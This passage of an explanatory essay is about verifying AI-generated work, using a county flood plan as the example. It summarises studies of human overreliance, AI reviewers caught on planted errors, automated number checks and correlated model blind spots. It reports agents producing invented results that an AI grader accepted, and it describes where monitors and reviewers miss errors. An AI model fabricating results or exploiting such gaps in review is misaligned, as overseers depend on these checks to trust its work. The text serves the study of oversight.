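The calculation may understate how much time GPT-5 saves, because it assumes that the expert discards every version that loses a comparison. Other experts rated many of the losing versions as usable but weaker than the human one. Lijo therefore considers the case where a failed version takes no time to fix. The model still takes 4.5 minutes and the review 109 minutes, so the expert can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as without the model.

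Newer models get closer to that limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human version in 84.9% of comparisons. GPT-5's 39% leaves out ties, so the two figures aren't comparable. But if the expert accepted every win or tie, and GPT-5.5 took as long as GPT-5, she would be about 2.3 times as fast letting the model try once and redoing the task herself where needed. Even with a perfect model, she would still spend 109 minutes on the review.

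Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the review finds every unsatisfactory result, so their speedups don't account for errors the review misses. They acknowledge that the figures also omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In about 3% of their ratings of GPT-5's losing versions, graders called the work harmful or dangerously wrong. In a flood plan, such an error could matter more than all the time saved.

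### Whether people check more when more is at stake

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to choose the true exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

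In one experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. They accepted wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher. This fits the formula, in which a larger loss justifies a longer check.

The other experiments varied how hard the AI's suggestions were to check. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI highlighted its proposed path than when it gave only an exit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. When the software coloured the path blue after it went through a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion.

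These results support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or pays better, but they don't confirm the exact times the formula gives. Nobody told the participants how often the AI was wrong, and the experiments didn't test whether they stopped checking at the best moment. A path through a wall is obviously wrong once someone sees it, unlike an outdated peak flow. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to high-stakes decisions or open-ended tasks.

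In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 812 people. When something was at stake, their share of correct answers was about six percentage points higher without AI advice and about seven points higher with it. These gains did not differ reliably, so people may have tried harder on every question rather than checking the AI's advice in particular.

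The reviewer's stakes may also differ from everyone else's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to verify the result. Even a rational worker can check too little if a mistake harms the worker less than the employer. The same happens in Lijo's formula if the county would lose 2,400 minutes to an error in the brief but the engineer expects to lose only 300 of her own. She will check for five minutes instead of 16 and miss errors eight times as often.

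Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in the ability to verify can separate a worker who checks the AI's work from one who accepts it unchecked. A county might get careful reviews from one engineer and none from a slightly less able colleague, even if both respond sensibly to their own incentives.

### Where the formula breaks down

#### Several errors in one product

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one important error and that repairs create no new ones, but the county's evidence file could contain ten wrong claims. If they are equally easy to find and the engineer keeps looking after each discovery, she can replace *q* with the expected number of errors. But their harms may not add up, since two errors that both make the levee too low still produce only one bad levee. Finding an error should also make her suspect there are more.

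#### Errors she would not recognise

The formula assumes that she would find any error eventually. If she could recognise only 40% of errors, however long she looked, and 5% of briefs contained an error, then 3% of briefs would contain one she could never find. The best length for a check would fall from 16 minutes to about 11, because she would catch fewer errors per minute. Errors would escape in 3.2% of briefs instead of 0.21%.

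This also means that a better system no longer lets through just as many errors. If the system cut its error rate from 5% to 0.5%, with the same share unrecognisable, the engineer would stop checking and errors would escape in 0.5% of briefs, well below 3.2%. For errors she can't recognise, a better AI system or a second person with different knowledge would help more than a longer check.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models the benefit of each inspection step as proportional to the checker's ability at that task, so more steps add nothing if the ability is zero. Unlike Lijo's formula, its model also accounts for false alarms. It holds their rate fixed, because a person could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

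#### An error rate nobody knows

The engineer can't look up the error rate for her county's briefs, but this matters less because the checking time she can justify grows only with the logarithm of that rate. A rate of 1% would justify about eight minutes, and a rate of 20% about 23. She could check for 20 minutes and lose little if the true rate turned out to be lower.

The harm from a missed error is harder to quantify. If the brief counts property value but not residents, tenants may lose protection, and the county can't express that loss in minutes of an engineer's time until it decides how much the loss matters. Some people wouldn't call the criterion an error. The formula can help the engineer decide how long to spend checking the building costs, but not how long the county should discuss whom the levee should protect.

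#### Errors that pass from phase to phase

Lijo's formula treats each draft separately, but errors in one phase of the flood plan can carry into later ones. If the engineer checks the peak flow thoroughly in the evidence file, the recommendation is less likely to contain a levee of the wrong height, so it needs a shorter check. If she misses the outdated source in that file, checking the recommendation for longer may not help. Calculating the five times separately therefore doesn't produce a good schedule for the whole workflow.

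*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm an agent's work in a multi-step task. In its simulations of shopping, image editing and a cooking game, tasks took longest when the user confirmed either very rarely or at nearly every step. Confirming rarely meant undoing a lot of work after a mistake, and confirming often took too much time in itself.

Splitting a review also gives sound work more chances to fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who tests a claim in several small checks and rejects it if any check fails. Each check the claim passes is further evidence that it is true. But a true claim may fail if the person makes a mistake or the AI gives a poor answer in any check. If the engineer divided her 16 minutes among five phases, she would have to weigh the errors she caught against the sound work she sent back.

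## What automated checks can take over

A program doesn't tire and costs little to run, so it can check all 200 claims in the county's evidence file, and nobody has to choose which ones to skip. There are three main kinds of automated check. Rule-based programs match each number or reference to a record. AI reviewers read the whole document and report the errors they find. AI critics also look for errors, but they pass their comments to a human reviewer, who decides how to act on them.

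### Matching numbers and references to records

The automated research system AutoResearchClaw strictly checks the numbers in its papers against its experimental results. As experiments run, it stores every result in a registry, including the average for each condition and the individual measurements behind it. It fills the paper's tables directly from this registry. After a model drafts the text, a program extracts every number and looks for it in the registry under the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the program rejects the paper. Elsewhere, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder. The model that writes the paper can read the registry but can't change it.

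The software checks each reference with up to four lookups. It tries the publication's permanent identifier, then searches the OpenAlex catalogue for similar titles, then tries a preprint server and finally the search engine Semantic Scholar. A language model then judges whether the reference is relevant, so this step, unlike the lookups, does not follow a fixed rule. The software deletes any reference it classifies as invented.

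Liu and colleagues tested removing the registry, again keeping the best of three automatic runs on each of the ten topics. With the registry, three papers scored high enough for acceptance. Without it, five did, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. The AI grader had passed these three papers despite errors that a simple lookup catches.

A match shows only where a number came from, so the registry passed the eight results of exactly zero error. The system's instructions for writing code call for a trial run that prints a warning when every condition gets the same score, but this didn't prevent the eight identical results. A program that blocks the draft would have been harder to ignore.

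The county's peak flow would pass both kinds of lookup, since it matches the study and the study exists. A program would need another rule to catch it, such as comparing the date of each source with a list of recent housing developments. The missing pump costs are easier to catch, because a program that adds up every cost in the plan's tables would get $43 million and flag the $31 million in the summary.

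### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 713 altered versions of papers from a major machine-learning conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten passages in each paper to undermine one of its main claims. Each model listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of cases, but its first guess was right in only 9%.

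In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure, and no system flagged the possibility that the researchers had left measures out.

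The buy-outs missing from the county's plan would probably be even harder to notice, because flood planners have no complete list of the options a plan should consider, whereas psychologists know which disclosures a paper should contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. Some of its other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers. The 11 systems in his results together made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper including duplicates. An engineer who had to read that many would soon tire, as a developer does when answering permission prompts. Litvak also built the test with Claude's help and did not check all 100 errors by hand.

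Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had 12 systems review the altered papers and clean copies of them. Eleven of the systems covered both fields. One of the 12 was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations and downloads cited papers to compare them with the claims.

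Skepthical did best in astrophysics, catching 70.6% of the errors, and GPT-5.5 with long instructions did best in machine learning, catching 81.1%. Two small models trained on human reviews caught less than 3% in either field. The table gives the astrophysics rate, then the machine-learning rate, for three of the strongest systems.

| Type of planted error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5, long instructions | Claude Code, long instructions |
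|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% |
| Equations | 74% / 78% | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% |
| Citations | 47% / 53% | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% |
| General issues, such as contradictions | 82% / 84% | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, particularly in astrophysics. Skepthical has to open the cited papers, while Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. Opening the papers made a large difference in astrophysics but not in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of the machine-learning literature. No model is likely to have learned a county's gauge records and drainage studies, so the county should require the software to open the sources it cites.

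Claude Code also did better with detailed instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 29% of the astrophysics errors and ran no calculations. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to test the numbers, and its overall rate rose to 61%. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error achieved most of this improvement, but 17% of Claude Code's flags on the clean astrophysics papers were then clearly false, compared with 3.5% under the detailed instructions.

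For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags on clean papers were clearly false. Flags about equations were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An engineer can therefore take most flags seriously, but many of those about equations will be false alarms. These rates leave out flags that the AI judges found ambiguous.

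Skepthical's citation and number checks failed mainly because the system never selected the claim for checking. An AI model decides which statements the other tools examine, and even accurate tools cannot catch errors in statements it leaves out. The county could reduce this risk by numbering all 200 claims and having the software report a result for each one, including those it could not check.

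### Scientists who graded the AI's criticisms

Tests with planted errors measure what a reviewer misses, but they give little information about the quality of its other comments. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in Nature and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

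The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model. The figure was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. When the AI reviewers were right, their criticisms tended to be more important than the best human's. About 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's. But each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit, so they may have included more minor ones.

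The AI reviewers were particularly good at tedious work. They opened the researchers' code and compared it with the paper. One of the scientists admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. The county's AI reviewer could likewise open the spreadsheet behind the cost estimate.

The AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN normally keep within their collaboration. It might similarly fault the county for lacking a study that no county of its size would commission. AI reviewers also reported information as missing when it was in the paper. Claude, for example, wrote that an air-pollution study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. The engineer can settle such a complaint quickly if the flag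 points to the relevant passage.

### AI judges of research agents

Some systems use an AI model to judge whether an agent's work is good enough, but these judges have a poor record. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges of research agents and found that all of them were less than 55% accurate. A grader with the same job accepted invented numbers in AutoResearchClaw's papers.

Kim and colleagues found a much higher figure when AI models rated criticisms instead of an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 88% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, and two experts agreed with each other 86% of the time. But the experts considered most criticisms correct, so a judge that approved everything would probably have scored above 80%. The model agreed with the experts only 57% of the time on how significant a criticism was, close to the 60% between two experts.

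The county could use an AI judge to send weak work back for another attempt, since a wrong verdict there would only lead to another run. It shouldn't let an AI judge approve the final plan.

### Why these scores can't be ranked

| Test | Material | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 altered machine-learning papers | Planted errors found within ten guesses | 39% |
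| Litvak | 10 psychology papers with 100 planted errors | Planted errors found, with no limit on comments | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 preprints with 357 planted errors | Planted errors found | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| Kim and colleagues | 82 papers without planted errors | AI criticisms that scientists judged correct | 86% |
| *Time to REFLECT* | Work by research agents | Correct verdicts by AI judges | Below 55% |

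AI reviewers' rates in the table rise from 39% in 2025 to 71% or more in 2026. Newer models are probably better, but researchers also chose errors of very different difficulty. Xi and colleagues discarded every error that the model which planted it judged too easy or was able to find. Only about 7% of the errors GPT-5 planted passed that filter, and GPT-5 later found 31% of those that made it into the test. If it could also have found everything the filter removed, its rate on the full set would have been about 95%.

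Litvak also changed his planted errors because the models caught nearly all of his first batch. Researchers therefore partly decide how hard a planted error is to catch, and nobody knows how closely any of these sets of errors resembles the mistakes an AI system makes in a flood plan.

Kim and colleagues' scores measure whether a reviewer's criticisms are correct, which is separate from how many errors the reviewer finds. A reviewer who makes one correct criticism and misses nine serious errors has a perfect score for correctness but a detection rate of 10%. In their later benchmark, with a limit of five criticisms per paper, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met the researchers' standard for quality, but the model raised only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made.

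None of the planted-error tests gave human reviewers the same papers, so the 71% doesn't show that an AI reviewer is better than the medical journal's reviewers, who found 29% of major errors. In all three tests, AI models also helped decide whether a reviewer had found an error. When Zubeldia and colleagues compared their AI judges with a person on one paper, the judges and the person agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the AI judges credited the reviewer with finding an error when the person did not.

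### Critics that help a human reviewer

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt to help people check AI work. OpenAI made it by training a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had just found it. People then compared different critiques of the code, and the training rewarded the model for critiques like the ones they preferred.

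OpenAI's CriticGPT model found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, tested ways to combine people and AI when checking facts. Combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

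A critic for the flood plan should show the engineer the gauge records next to the peak flow before giving an opinion. That would probably help more than general advice about what to look up, which did not help the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers.

A person with automated help may still add little. In Anthropic's permission experiment, people stopped only six of the dangerous commands that the screening model missed, but they worked without its help, because they never saw its verdicts.

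A critic also creates work, because someone has to read its comments. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 listed about 8.5 suspicious passages per paper and found the planted error in 39% of cases. At ten minutes per passage, a person would spend about three and a half hours for every planted error found. They might also find real errors, and a critic would do much better on easier errors. But a county that budgets no time to read the critic's comments will gain little from them.

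A journal editor with both human and AI reviews would learn of more problems than from either set alone. About a quarter of the AI criticisms that Kim and colleagues collected appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. The three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' points. The study didn't test whether seeing the AI's comments would help a human reviewer write a better review.

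### Whether a checker shares the author's blind spots

A second checker, human or AI, adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first, and this is the main objection to having AI check AI. If the model that wrote the plan rates a four-inch rise downstream as minor, a second copy of that model will probably do the same. Models from different companies may also share errors, since companies train them on much of the same text.

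*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of more than 350 models, supports the objection. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A county that buys two leading models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

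The planted-error tests also show that the systems' misses were partly related. If the misses of Litvak's 11 systems had been unrelated, almost none of the 100 errors would have escaped all of them, but every one of the 11 systems missed the same seven. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, and some errors may be hard for any reader, but the county would miss those seven errors whatever the reason.

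AI reviewers also tend to make the same points as each other. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, and found that two AI criticisms made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human criticisms. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have pushed the models towards the same obvious problems. Even so, replacing several human reviewers with several AI ones would probably reduce the range of criticism.

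Supporters of AI checking reply that different models still catch different errors, and Litvak's results also support this. Pooling the general-purpose models' findings raised the total from 71 to 91, while running the same model again found nothing new.

Zubeldia and colleagues found the clearest case of independence. In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code caught the same errors in numbers and citations hardly more often than chance would predict. If the two tools do catch errors independently, together they would catch about 98% of the number errors and 61% of the citation errors. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, although Skepthical also used models from OpenAI and Google. Their different procedures probably mattered too, since one had to open the cited papers and the other wrote its own calculations.

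The test by Xi and colleagues comes close to having a model check its own work. GPT-5 planted errors, and the researchers kept only the ones that a fresh copy of GPT-5 failed to find. In the final test, other models caught some of these errors. DeepSeek found 28%, and the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI found between 14% and 19%. But GPT-5 found 31% on this second attempt. This was partly because the scoring was more lenient, but some of its earlier misses were probably due to chance rather than a consistent inability to find those errors.

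All five models did worse on errors GPT-5 had planted than on those Gemini had planted. Errors that one model misses may also be hard for other models, or GPT-5 may have planted subtler ones. Xi and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Checking the plan against different evidence may help the county more than checking it with a different model. Five models that read the same outdated study will all accept the peak flow, but a single model that calculates the flow from the gauge records could find the problem, even if it wrote the plan.

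### Which of the county's errors a machine can screen

| Error in the flood plan | What a machine could do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps missing from the cost | Add up all costs and compare the sum with the summary and the budget | Confirm that the levee needs the pumps |
| Outdated peak flow | Recalculate it from the gauge records and flag the difference | Decide which figure is right |
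| False claim that state engineers ruled out the danger downstream | Ask for the engineers' report and compare it with the claim | Decide how much risk to the town is acceptable |
| Missing buy-outs | Compare the options with a standard list | Write the list and look for options it lacks |
| Benefit measured by property value | Show which households lose protection under other criteria | Choose the criterion |

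The check on pump costs is the best one to automate because the rule is simple, the numbers are already in the plan, and a false alarm takes minutes to resolve. The engineer doesn't need to repeat the addition, but somebody should test the program on a plan with a known mistake before anyone relies on it.

A program can also do most of the checking needed to find the outdated peak flow if the county gives it the gauge records and tells it to recalculate. A hydrologist then has to judge whether the new figure is better, since the program may have chosen an unsuitable method.

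The false claim about the state engineers is harder for software to catch. If the software requires a supporting document and finds none, it can flag the claim without any judgement. If a report exists but covers a smaller levee, the software has to detect that the claim goes beyond its source. AI reviewers still miss many errors of this kind, and an error here could flood a town, so the engineer should open this report herself.

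With a standard list of flood-protection options, a program could compare the plan against the list and detect that buy-outs were missing. Without one, the county would be relying on AI reviewers to catch omissions, which every system in Litvak's test failed to do. People who know local conditions need to update the list regularly, or the program will keep approving plans that leave out the same new option.

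Software can calculate how the ranking of the options would change if the brief counted residents instead of property value. The engineer and the residents can then discuss a concrete result, but no calculation can settle whether a cheap house with five people in it deserves more protection than an expensive one with two.
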